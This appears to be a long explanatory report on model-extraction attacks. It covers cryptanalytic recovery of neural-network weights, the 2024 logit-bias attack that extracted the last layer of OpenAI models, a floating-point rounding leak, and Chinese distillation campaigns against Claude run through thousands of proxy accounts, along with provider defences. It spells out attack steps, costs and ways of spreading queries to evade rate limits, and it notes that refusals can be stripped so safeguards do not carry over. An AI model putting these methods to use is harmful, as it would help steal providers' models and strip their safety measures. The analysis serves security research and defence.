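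An attacker who wants only an approximate copy can ignore such a bump. A copy that always outputs zero has an average squared error of less than 10⁻¹⁰ on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Chen, Klivans and Meka showed that corners this close together arise only from groups of nearly identical neurons, which a much smaller network can approximate. Their algorithm measures slopes at the middle of many short intervals, treats the differences between these slopes as candidate neurons, and uses linear regression to find the combination that best fits the original. The guarantee depends on limits on the weights because a tall, narrow bump would cause more error.

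An attacker seems to need to choose the queries. Nobody has a polynomial-time method for this problem that uses only random examples, and several partial lower bounds suggest that no such method exists. The attacker's inputs may therefore look quite unlike ordinary traffic to a provider that sees them, because the search for corners uses inputs packed closely along straight lines.

Chen, Klivans and Meka suggest that lower bounds on query complexity could help providers decide how many queries to allow each user. Their theorem can't do this, because it is an upper bound and shows only that the number of queries is polynomial.

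### Why the worst case protects so little

Jagielski and colleagues proved a lower bound on queries that seems to favor providers. They considered inputs between 0 and 1 that can each take *p* different values, such as the 256 brightness levels of a pixel. For any *k* up to the number of inputs, some networks of width 3*k* and depth 2 take Θ(pᵏ) queries to copy exactly, even if the attacker sees the logits. Θ(pᵏ) means proportional to pᵏ, up to constant factors.

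Such a network works like a combination lock. Three neurons can produce a bump that equals 1 at one secret value of an input and 0 at all the others. With one bump for each of *k* inputs, the bumps sum to *k* only if every input has its secret value. A final neuron subtracts *k* − 1 from the sum and applies the ReLU, so the network outputs 1 for the right combination and 0 for everything else. The attacker learns almost nothing from a wrong guess. Ten inputs of 256 levels have 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations, but the bumps need only 30 neurons.

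Someone with the weights can read the ten secret values directly from them, without any queries, which is a large advantage in this case. But the lock protects very little, because a copy that always answers zero is right for every combination except one. The lower bound applies only to attackers who need the copy to be exact everywhere.

Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce such a lock. A neuron that stays at zero on all the training examples gets a gradient of zero, so training doesn't shape it into a lock. A developer could add a lock deliberately, for example as a hidden mark to identify copies, but the attacker could still copy the rest of the network.

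Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof of another lower bound, for deep networks with random weights. To imitate these networks, a broad class of learning methods, including ordinary gradient descent, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth. Trained networks are far from random, so this bound doesn't protect them either. Still, these bounds show that anyone who claims an efficient attack on all networks must assume something that rules out the hard ones.

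### When the attacker sees only labels

Hiding the raw output means an attacker needs many more queries to copy a model. With hard-label access, an attacker can still copy a linear classifier by finding points where its decision changes. For a model with 784 inputs, 784 suitable points determine the boundary. Locating each with 40 steps of binary search takes about 31,000 queries in total, compared with 785 when the raw output is visible. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by the same positive number leaves the decisions unchanged, so the attacker can't find their overall scale and doesn't need to.

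In a ReLU network the decision boundary consists of flat pieces. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used these pieces in the first attack that can in theory copy such a network from labels alone. For *n* neurons, *d* inputs and a precision of ε, they put the cost at about

d × 2ⁿ × log₂(1/ε) queries

With 1,024 inputs, four neurons and a precision of about one in a billion, the bound is roughly 490,000 queries. With 40 neurons it is 3 × 10¹⁶. The computation required grows even faster, at about n × 2^(n² + n + k) steps for *n* neurons and *k* hidden layers. With two hidden layers, that is about 17 million steps for four neurons and 5 × 10³⁴ for ten. The deeper networks in the experiments had no more than four neurons.

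In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) describe this earlier attack as polynomial in queries and exponential only in time, which conflicts with the 2ⁿ in the formula given by the attack's designers. Their new attack aims to be polynomial in both. It follows the decision boundary to points where the boundary changes direction because a neuron switches on or off. These points let the attacker learn about neurons inside the network, even though the service reports only labels. They applied the new attack to an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters, and estimated that the earlier attack would have needed 2²⁵⁶ steps.

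Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) qualify that result in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* They examined neurons that are almost always active, which an attacker can measure directly only by finding inputs that switch them off. In their experiments, some of these neurons took exponentially more queries to switch off as the network got deeper. Ignoring these neurons spoils the copy of every later layer, but the team found a way to work out their combined effect from corners in the next layer, which avoids the exponential search.

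The other qualification is that the 2024 experiments on trained networks used the networks' internal values to determine the signs, as *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) explains. The experiments showed that the method could work, but an attacker without the weights would have needed a great many queries to replace those values.

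Ito and colleagues then used only labels to carry out the whole attack on trained networks. They found the signs from points they had already collected, so this step took no further queries. The networks had 784 inputs and either four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, giving them about 13,500 or 14,100 parameters. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random noise inputs.

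| | Four hidden layers | Six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 5.3 billion | 106 billion |
| Queries per parameter | 390,000 | 7.5 million |
| Cost at $2.40 per thousand | $13 million | $250 million |
| Time at 4,000 queries a minute | 2.5 years | 50 years |

Nearly all the queries went into finding places where the boundary changes direction. The attack collected 20,000 of these for the smaller networks, at about 266,000 queries each. At each one, the attacker has to measure the boundary's direction on both sides, one input at a time, and every measurement needs its own search.

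The 2020 attack needed about 3 million queries for a network seven times as large, because the attacker could see the raw output. Hiding the raw output therefore does much more to prevent exact copying than any plausible rate limit. It protects far less against an attacker who only wants to fool a classifier, which the RayS attack did in 328 queries.

### Theory for language models

None of these attacks can copy a complete language model. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) describes recovering one Transformer block, the unit that large language models stack dozens of times. The block was a simplified one that omitted the part that encodes word order. Limited precision was again an obstacle. Researchers have recovered only the last layer of commercial models, as the next section describes.

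Theorists have instead asked when an attacker can copy a language model's behaviour without finding its weights. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, treat a model as a table of probabilities. Each row is a possible beginning of a text, each column is a possible continuation, and each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The rank of the table is the number of rows needed to produce all the others as weighted sums. Here is a small example:

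| Beginning | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Row C is the average of rows A and B, so the rank is 2. An attacker who knows A and B, and knows that C is their average, doesn't need to query any continuation of C.

The full table is far too large to write down, but if its rank is low, a few well-chosen beginnings represent all the others. Liu and Moitra proved that an attacker can then copy the model with a number of queries polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the desired accuracy. For each query, the attacker chooses a beginning and receives one random continuation, much as with an ordinary chatbot. The main difficulty was that small errors can multiply with every token, so the algorithm corrects for this at each step. The finished copy can produce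 any amount of text without further queries.

This covers hidden Markov models, an older and much simpler kind of language model. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) found that in modern models, the logits have much more of this structure than the probabilities do. The paper uses centred logits, which are the log probabilities of the next token minus their average over the vocabulary. In the three-token example near the start, the log probabilities were −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, with an average of −1.41, so the centred logits are 1, 0 and −1.

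Each row of their table is again a beginning, *h*, and each column pairs a further piece of text *f* with a possible next token *z*. The entry is the centred logit of *z* after *h* followed by *f*. A model has logit rank *d* if no table of this kind has a rank above *d*. Real models only come close to this, so the researchers also define an approximate version, in which the entries differ from those of a rank-*d* table by at most ε on average.

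They prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can copy any model with approximately low logit rank. They assume the attacker can send any text and receive the log probabilities of all possible next tokens. The copy's error is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of texts. This error is at most a polynomial in ε, *d*, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

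The guarantee is useful only if the error ε falls like 1/d^C as the rank *d* grows, for a sufficiently large constant *C*. Golowich and colleagues measured the error on OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, for ranks from 5 to 500, and found that it fell only like 1/d^0.1. At that rate, raising the rank a hundredfold reduces the error by 37%, and halving the error requires a rank 1,024 times as high.

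Suppose, as an invented example, that the copy's error were *d* times ε. If ε fell like 1/d², the error would fall like 1/d, and the attacker could make it as small as they liked by using a higher rank. If ε fell like 1/d^0.1, the error would grow like d^0.9, so a higher rank would make the guarantee worse. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that anyone can copy a real language model with a practical number of queries. It doesn't rule this out either, because an algorithm can work better than its proof guarantees.

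The researchers tried a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy wrote readable sentences, including one about an upset baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

An earlier result by the same three researchers may matter more for monitoring. They found that if a model has low logit rank, someone can generate its answer to one prompt by querying it only on unrelated prompts. A classifier that checks each exchange for forbidden subjects might not flag these queries. But the method uses logits, and customers report that some newer models from Google and OpenAI no longer return log probabilities.

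### A bound from counting bits

The counting argument used earlier for yes-or-no filters also gives a lower bound for exact copies of any model. If a service can return *V* different tokens, *N* tokens of output can form at most V^N different texts, so the attacker can tell apart at most that many models. To identify one file among all possible files of the same size, they therefore need

N ≥ number of weights × bits per weight / log₂ V

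A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most 16.6 bits, so an exact copy needs at least about 4.8 × 10¹¹ tokens.

The bound treats every possible file as a different model, although reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the function. This makes little difference, because a layer of 10,000 neurons with 10,000 inputs each holds 800 million bits, and ignoring the order of the neurons saves only about 118,000 of them. Patterns in trained weights could reduce the number of bits further if the attacker knew about them in advance.

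In practice, a token reveals far less than 16.6 bits about the weights, because much of any text is predictable and some of the unpredictable part comes from random sampling. If each token revealed one bit, the attacker would need 8 × 10¹² tokens.

At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the minimum of 4.8 × 10¹¹ tokens would cost $4.8 million. Twenty-four accounts, each with a monthly spending cap of $200,000, could buy them in a month, so the counting bound alone would not stop a wealthy attacker. The main obstacle is that no known attack comes close to that minimum. If an attack needed 30 queries per weight, as the 2020 attack did on its largest network, copying a trillion weights would take 3 × 10¹³ queries. Even at the twentieth of a cent per query that AISI paid in its attack on Anthropic's classifiers, they would cost $15 billion.

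The bound also depends on what the service returns. If answers included a 16-bit logit for each of the 100,000 tokens, each could carry up to 1.6 million bits, and the minimum would drop to 5 million answers. The true minimum would be higher because the logits aren't independent, but the comparison shows how much a provider can raise the bound by returning only text.

The bound doesn't apply to copying behaviour, because the attacker doesn't need to recover one particular set of weights. Many different sets of weights can do a task equally well, including much smaller ones. The 250 labels that Jagielski and colleagues used in their house-number experiment carried at most 830 bits, far too little to determine the weights of an image classifier. They were enough for an accurate copy because the copy learned mostly from the attackers' own pictures. With distillation, an attacker can similarly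 start from an open-weight model already trained on languages, facts and programming, and use the queries only for the abilities it lacks.

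## Extracting the last layer of OpenAI's models in 2024

In 2024, two research teams independently showed how to copy the last layer of a commercial language model by querying it. The attack took millions of queries, and rate limits could delay it by only days or weeks. OpenAI and Google responded by restricting what customers could learn from each answer.

### Why the last layer is exposed

A language model condenses its input text into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list, *h*, is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, producing one number per token, called a logit. The vocabulary is usually much larger than *h*. LLaMA 65B, a Meta model from 2023, computes all 32,000 of its logits from the same 8,192 numbers, so the logits can't vary independently.

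Here is a model with four tokens and a width of two. Its hidden states for prompts A, B and C are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1).

| Token | Weights in the last layer | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The logit of token 4 for prompt A, for example, is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. An attacker who sees only the logits can see that column C equals column B minus column A. Every further prompt also gives some combination of columns A and B, so the attacker can conclude that *h* is 2. With a real model, the attacker collects logits for slightly more than *h* prompts and finds the point at which each new column is a combination of earlier ones. This limit is exact because it follows from the shape of the layer, whereas the low rank that Golowich and colleagues measured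 in language models was approximate.

Columns A and B also give the attacker a working copy of the layer, because any logits the model can produce are a combination of the two. The copy equals the original matrix multiplied by an unknown 2-by-2 matrix. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that queries can never fully remove this ambiguity, because the earlier layers could transform the hidden state and the last layer could reverse the change. Most models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, which lets an attacker narrow the ambiguity to a rotation or reflection. But this takes about *h*²/2 columns instead of *h*, or 8.4 million for a model 4,096 wide, and the team tried it only on a model with 14 million parameters.

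Because computers round numbers, no column of real logits is an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore calculates how much the columns vary in each independent direction and looks for a sudden drop, which marks the model's width. On five of six open models, this method found the width to within one. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the drop came at 757 instead of 768, because the model made almost no use of the other 11 dimensions. Storing the weights of LLaMA 7B in 8 or even 4 bits did not hide its width. This attack is much better suited to commercial models than the attacks that made exact copies of small networks, because those needed 64-bit outputs.

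### Getting the logits from a commercial service

The team knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a logit bias from −100 to 100 to up to 300 tokens at a time.

These two options together were enough. The attacker uses the bias to lift four chosen tokens into the top five, next to the token the model favours anyway. The service then returns log probabilities for all five, and for each chosen token the attacker calculates

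original gap = its log probability − the favourite's log probability − bias

Suppose the attacker adds 20 to one token's logit, and the service then returns log probabilities of −0.01 for that token and −5.01 for the token that was previously most likely. The first token's logit is now 5 higher than the other's, so it was originally 15 lower.

Each query yields four logits. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, collecting all the logits for one prompt takes 25,000 queries. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens, copying the layer takes about

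h × V / 4 queries

or 102 million for a model 4,096 wide. Finding only the width takes about *h*²/4, or 4.2 million, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than *h* tokens for each prompt. Carlini and colleagues reduced these numbers further by using the bias to make the model repeat one token many times. Each repetition lengthened the text, so one query returned log probabilities for several different texts.

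### What the attack cost

OpenAI gave the team permission to attack five of its models and confirmed the widths the team found. The table gives results for four of the models. The query counts are upper limits, and the team estimated the figures for copying the GPT-3.5 layers without carrying out that part of the attack.

| Model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost | Queries to copy the layer | Cost |
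|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 2 million | $1 | 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 4 million | $2 | 40 million | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | 40 million | $200 | 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | 40 million | $800 | 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 (estimate) |

The fifth model, babbage-002, was 1,536 dimensions wide and cost about the same to attack as babbage. OpenAI asked the team not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, and the team deleted the data it had collected.

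The other team, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), published its own estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities from it and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose a power of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measured number. Their estimate of the width is plausible, but it requires about 500 of the outputs to have been faulty. They also guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, as most known models of that width do.

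Finlayson and colleagues calculated that copying the last layer of such a model would cost $410 to $512 if the service always gave the same answer to the same query. OpenAI's answers varied, perhaps because slightly different copies of the model were running on different machines. Allowing for this raised the estimate to $2,724, close to the other team's lower figure.

In early 2024, OpenAI allowed its highest tier of customers 10,000 requests a minute to gpt-3.5-turbo, according to a table in a forum thread started by a developer, Piercarlo. At that rate, 40 million queries would take about 67 hours and 400 million would take about 28 days. Twenty accounts would cut those times to less than three and a half hours and about 33 hours. The limit of two million tokens a minute made no difference, since it allowed 200 tokens per request and the simplest queries needed about nine.

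OpenAI's limits are no tighter now. Cable (2026) reports in *OpenAI API Rate Limits* that OpenAI's flagship models accept 15,000 requests a minute from any organization that has bought $500 of credit. At that rate, 400 million queries would take 18.5 days.

### How little of the model the attacker gets

LLaMA 65B's last layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model. An attacker who copied this layer from a closed model of the same shape could not run the model, because they would still lack the other 99.6% of the weights, which turn text into a hidden state. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer.

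The extracted layer still has some uses. The model's width gives a rough idea of its total size, which developers often keep secret. The layer also works as a fingerprint. Finlayson and colleagues showed on open models that outputs from one version of a model don't fit the last layer of the version before or after it. Customers could use this to check whether a provider has secretly changed a model or is selling someone else's.

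An attacker who has the layer also needs fewer queries to get all the logits for a new prompt, because about 4,096 of them are enough to work out the other 96,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this cuts the number of calls per prompt from 20,000 to 800. One attacker could pay to extract the layer and publish it, and others could then use it until the provider changes the model.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they explain that the attack relies on a property of matrix multiplication and that a single nonlinear step breaks it. Every deeper layer has such a step between it and the logits.

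Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that very different weights below the last layer can produce the same outputs, so the obstacle to recovering them is more than a missing technique. In a toy model, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one deeper matrix (87.5%) without affecting any output. That percentage comes from the toy model's design, in which the inputs used only 8 of 64 dimensions, so it doesn't show what share of a real model's weights could be changed this way. An attacker who wants a copy that behaves the same way doesn't need weights that never affect an output, so the example is better evidence against recovering a developer's exact weights than against making such a copy.

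### Defences and their side effects

The simplest defence is to remove the logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to obtain all the logits without it. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not exposed to this attack. But customers use the bias to steer a model's wording, for example to limit it to a fixed set of answers. Letting customers only forbid tokens would be enough for some of them and would still stop the attack.

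A provider can instead offer both logit bias and log probabilities but forbid customers to use them together. The attacker then sees only which token the model outputs, and has to raise another token's bias until the model outputs that one instead. A binary search over the bias takes about ten queries per logit. Carlini and colleagues reduced this to 3.7 by testing many tokens at once, compared with a quarter of a query when they could see log probabilities. They estimated that the attack would cost about ten times as much overall. That would raise the estimates for the GPT-3.5 models to between $20,000 and $80,000. If the number of queries rose in proportion, one account would need about nine months instead of 28 days.

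In this setting, the attack uses close to the proven minimum number of queries. Counting bits shows that any method needs about 3 queries per logit to reach the team's precision, if the logits are independent and evenly spread. Real logits don't meet either condition, so an attack that needs fewer queries may exist.

Adding random noise to the logits makes the copy less accurate, but it also makes the service's probabilities less useful and hides the model's width poorly. When Khilar added noise to a toy model 64 wide, the error in the copied matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the estimated width was still 64 at every level tested. Carlini and colleagues suggest disguising the width by adding dimensions that contain only noise. They made GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, appear to be 1,024 wide.

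A provider could also limit the number of biased queries for each prompt. The attacker needs at least *h* logits from the same prompt, so with five logits per query, a limit of 819 would hide any width of 4,096 or more. The limit must not depend on the model's width, or it would reveal the width. The provider must also keep track of every prompt its customers send. An attacker could divide the queries for one prompt among several accounts, so the provider would have to count queries from all customers together. Someone who reached the limit early would then learn that other customers had sent the same prompt, which is a privacy risk.

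### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues thought of the attack in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They warned the affected companies that December and allowed the usual 90 days before publishing. Google changed its service first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combined log probabilities with a logit bias, which made the attack more expensive but still possible.

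Customers noticed OpenAI's change. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's forum, a user found that the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the log probabilities. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, reported that the service now returned the top 20 log probabilities instead of the top five. Customers could therefore see log probabilities for more of the most likely tokens, but could no longer use the bias to reveal those of unlikely ones.

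Finlayson and colleagues doubted that this was enough. Someone who had already copied the layer could use the slower search on about 4,096 tokens and calculate the rest. OpenAI seemed to be relying on the cost of the first copy, which an attacker pays only once for each model.

As of December 2026, OpenAI still lets developers set a logit bias from −100 to 100 on some models. Google's Gemini service had no such option when a developer asked for one in a thread on the company's forum, *We need a logit_bias parameter*. The respondent promised to pass the idea on as a feature request.

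### A leak through rounding

A service that returns only the chosen token can still leak more than the differences between its logits. In exact arithmetic, customers can't learn the logits' absolute level, even from log probabilities. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found a way to learn it from rounding. In the common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two, for example from about 0.0000019 just below 32 to about 0.0000038 just above it.

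Two tokens might have logits of 30 and 28, or of 29.875 and 27.875. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but an attacker can tell the cases apart by which token the service chooses. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and 4.00000143 to the second's, which in exact arithmetic puts the second token ahead by 0.00000143. In the first case the totals are about 32, where this lead is less than half the gap between adjacent representable numbers and rounds away. The tokens tie, and the service chooses the first if it breaks ties in that token's favour. In the second case the totals are just below 32, where the gap is smaller. The lead is more than half of that gap and rounds up, so the service chooses the second token.

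Under suitable conditions, the method finds the exact logits of two tokens in at most 52 queries. In tests on three programs that companies use to run language models, a fuller version succeeded in all 384 attempts and needed an average of 118.5 calls.

Chen and Gong then copied the last layer of a tiny model with 260,000 parameters, using only its token choices. This took about 14,300 choices for each prompt. The new method accounted for 1.8% of them, and the rest were used to find ordinary differences between logits. Rounding therefore makes the copy more complete but doesn't reduce the number of choices the attack needs, and it gives no access to deeper layers.

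The researchers ran the programs themselves under fixed settings. On a busy commercial service, logits can shift slightly with the number of requests the computer handles at once, which would make the attack harder. In their tests, a provider could stop the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. Unlike the 2024 restrictions, this fix need not take any options away from customers.

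### Whether the answer matters more than the number of queries

The information in each answer matters far more for copying the last layer than any realistic rate limit. The table applies Carlini and colleagues' query rates to a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and it leaves out the trick of repeating tokens. The times assume one account sending 10,000 requests a minute.

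| What the service offers | Queries to copy the layer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | about 4,100 | 25 seconds |
| Top five log probabilities and logit bias | 102 million | 7 days |
| Only the chosen token, with logit bias | 1.5 billion | 105 days |
| Only the chosen token, without logit bias | no known attack | – |

Returning five log probabilities instead of all the logits multiplies the number of queries the attack needs by 25,000, and hiding the log probabilities multiplies it by another 15. To cause the same 15-fold delay with a rate limit, a provider would have to lower the limit from 10,000 requests a minute to fewer than 700. That would inconvenience large customers, and an attacker could get around it with 15 accounts.

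A provider can make scores less reliable for customers it suspects, rather than withholding scores altogether. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) proposes keeping a flagged account open but adding random noise to the scores it receives. The provider chooses how much accuracy the account should lose, and the method calculates the noise needed for a given model. With settings fitted to each model, the actual accuracy was typically within about 1% of the target.

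An attacker can reduce the noise by sending the same input repeatedly and averaging the scores. Averaging *M* answers divides the noise's variance by *M*, and Wang and colleagues proved that no other method does better in the worst case. Reducing the variance to a hundredth therefore takes at least 100 queries for each input. If the provider always adds the same noise to the same input, repeating the input doesn't help, and the attacker has to find slightly different inputs that produce almost the same scores.

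This measures how many queries an attacker needs to recover the scores for one input. Training a copy of the model combines information from many inputs, and Wang and colleagues say the minimum number of queries for that is still unknown. The method can also harm honest customers, because a customer who is wrongly flagged keeps their account but gets worse scores and may not realise it.

Withholding scores does much less to protect a model's abilities. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, first worked out how much an attacker can't know when a service returns only the *K* highest logits. None of the hidden logits can be higher than the lowest one shown, τ. If *M* tokens are hidden and *Z* is the sum of exp(logit) over the tokens shown, the hidden tokens' total probability can be anything from zero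 to

U = M exp(τ) / (Z + M exp(τ))

Suppose a model has ten tokens and the service shows two, with logits of 2 and 0. Then *Z* is 8.39 and *M* is 8, so the hidden tokens could have up to 49% of the probability.

For a small Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, *U* averaged 0.908 when the service showed the top 20 logits and still averaged 0.809 when it showed the top 100. Services such as OpenAI's return true log probabilities instead, so the attacker can calculate the hidden tokens' total probability exactly. The attacker is then uncertain only about how that total is divided among the hidden tokens, and this uncertainty averaged 0.176 when the service showed the top 20.

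Nie and colleagues then tried to copy a skill. They trained the Qwen3 model on school mathematics, which raised its score on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to teach the original version the same skill using different kinds of output from the trained one. Learning from the top logits recovered 12% of the improvement, learning from all the logits recovered 56%, and learning from written solutions recovered 96%.

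The copy started from the same base model as the original, which probably made all three methods work better than they would for a competitor. The logits also covered only the next token at points in a fixed text, while the written solutions showed each step of the reasoning. An attacker who could get logits for every step of a solution might do better. But the text alone was almost enough, and a provider can't withhold that from paying customers.

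## Copying Claude and GPT through thousands of accounts, 2024 to 2026

Distillation requires only a model's text output, which a provider has to send its customers even if it hides the model's scores. According to US companies and security agencies, Chinese AI developers have been collecting text from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and other American models for distillation since late 2024. They used thousands of accounts at a time, so per-account limits made little difference.

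### What the student learns from the teacher

Researchers call the model that learns by distillation the student, and the model it learns from the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, so that it becomes more likely to write the same text. For each token the teacher wrote, the student's error in bits is

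error = −log₂ q

where *q* is the probability the student gave to that token. If *q* is 0.9, the error is 0.15 bits and there is little to learn. If *q* is 0.01, the error is 6.6 bits. Suppose the student gives 95% of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other 5% a probability of 0.01. The average error is about 0.48 bits per token, and the few surprising tokens account for 70% of it.

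Training has to change the student model only where it differs from the model it is copying, which helps explain why behaviour is so much easier to copy than weights.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that about 800,000 examples were enough to raise a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a hard school mathematics contest to 72.6%, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher model.

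Much of the value of copied outputs lies in the reasoning that current models write before they answer. The reasoning for a mathematics problem shows every step, even when the answer is a single number. American providers now hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes protected reasoning as the model's internal record for working through a task, and warns that it can reveal information withheld from the final answer.

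According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. If the student scored 60% before training, the summaries would have given it 58% of the gain available from the full reasoning. If it started at 40%, they would have given it 79%. Hiding the reasoning therefore reduces a distiller's gain but leaves more than half of it in both cases.

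OpenAI found a difference in the same direction. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that when OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, those given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries.

A distiller can also use the teacher model to grade answers. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to score answers against lists of criteria. A developer can use such scores in reinforcement learning to train the student model to write answers Claude would rate highly, including ones Claude never wrote. Because grading takes few tokens, a distiller can gain more than the volume of text it collects would suggest.

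A distiller can leave refusals out of the training data, so the provider's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic researchers found that reasoning learned from a frontier model also helps the copy with subjects the collected exchanges barely cover, including dangerous ones.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three targeted Claude's reasoning, and Moonshot and MiniMax also targeted its skill at programming and using software tools.

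Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy networks. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, as Just Security notes.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

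Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic has not released the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify the attributions. Its announcement includes no response from the three companies.

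The numbers soon grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and over 23 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek, which accounted for under 1% of the total in February, sent over 12.1 million in 14 days in July. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, sent over 3.4 million in 17 days.

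### Why limits on each account did not bind

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. At 4,000 requests a minute, the lowest limit given earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, one account could send that many in ten seconds. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, at $10 per million tokens, usage would have cost about $13 per account on average, below the lowest monthly spending cap of $500. The whole collection would have cost about $320,000.

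The later campaigns show the same pattern. In the table, the last column is the number of exchanges divided by the number of accounts.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on Claude | up to February 2026 | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba on Claude, at its peak | one day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Moonshot's relayed customer requests to Claude | ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
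| Xiaomi on Claude | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 |
| Suspected distillers on OpenAI's models | 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

These are averages of rounded totals, and some accounts will have been much busier than others. Still, to reduce Alibaba's peak to a tenth, a provider would have had to limit each account to about 86 exchanges a day. Many programmers need more than that, and Alibaba could have kept up its pace under that limit by using 35,000 accounts. No usable limit would have hindered the users in the last row, who sent four prompts each.

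The distillers' real constraint was the supply of accounts. Proxy networks open them with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use login details and keys stolen from legitimate customers. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. In late 2025, Anthropic reported banning accounts at a rate that would reach 24,000 in only about three days.

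Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organization behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together. It recognised the earlier campaigns partly by their repetitive prompts, but these are missing when a distiller collects exchanges that real people started for their own purposes. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers, and saved exchanges as training data. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors.

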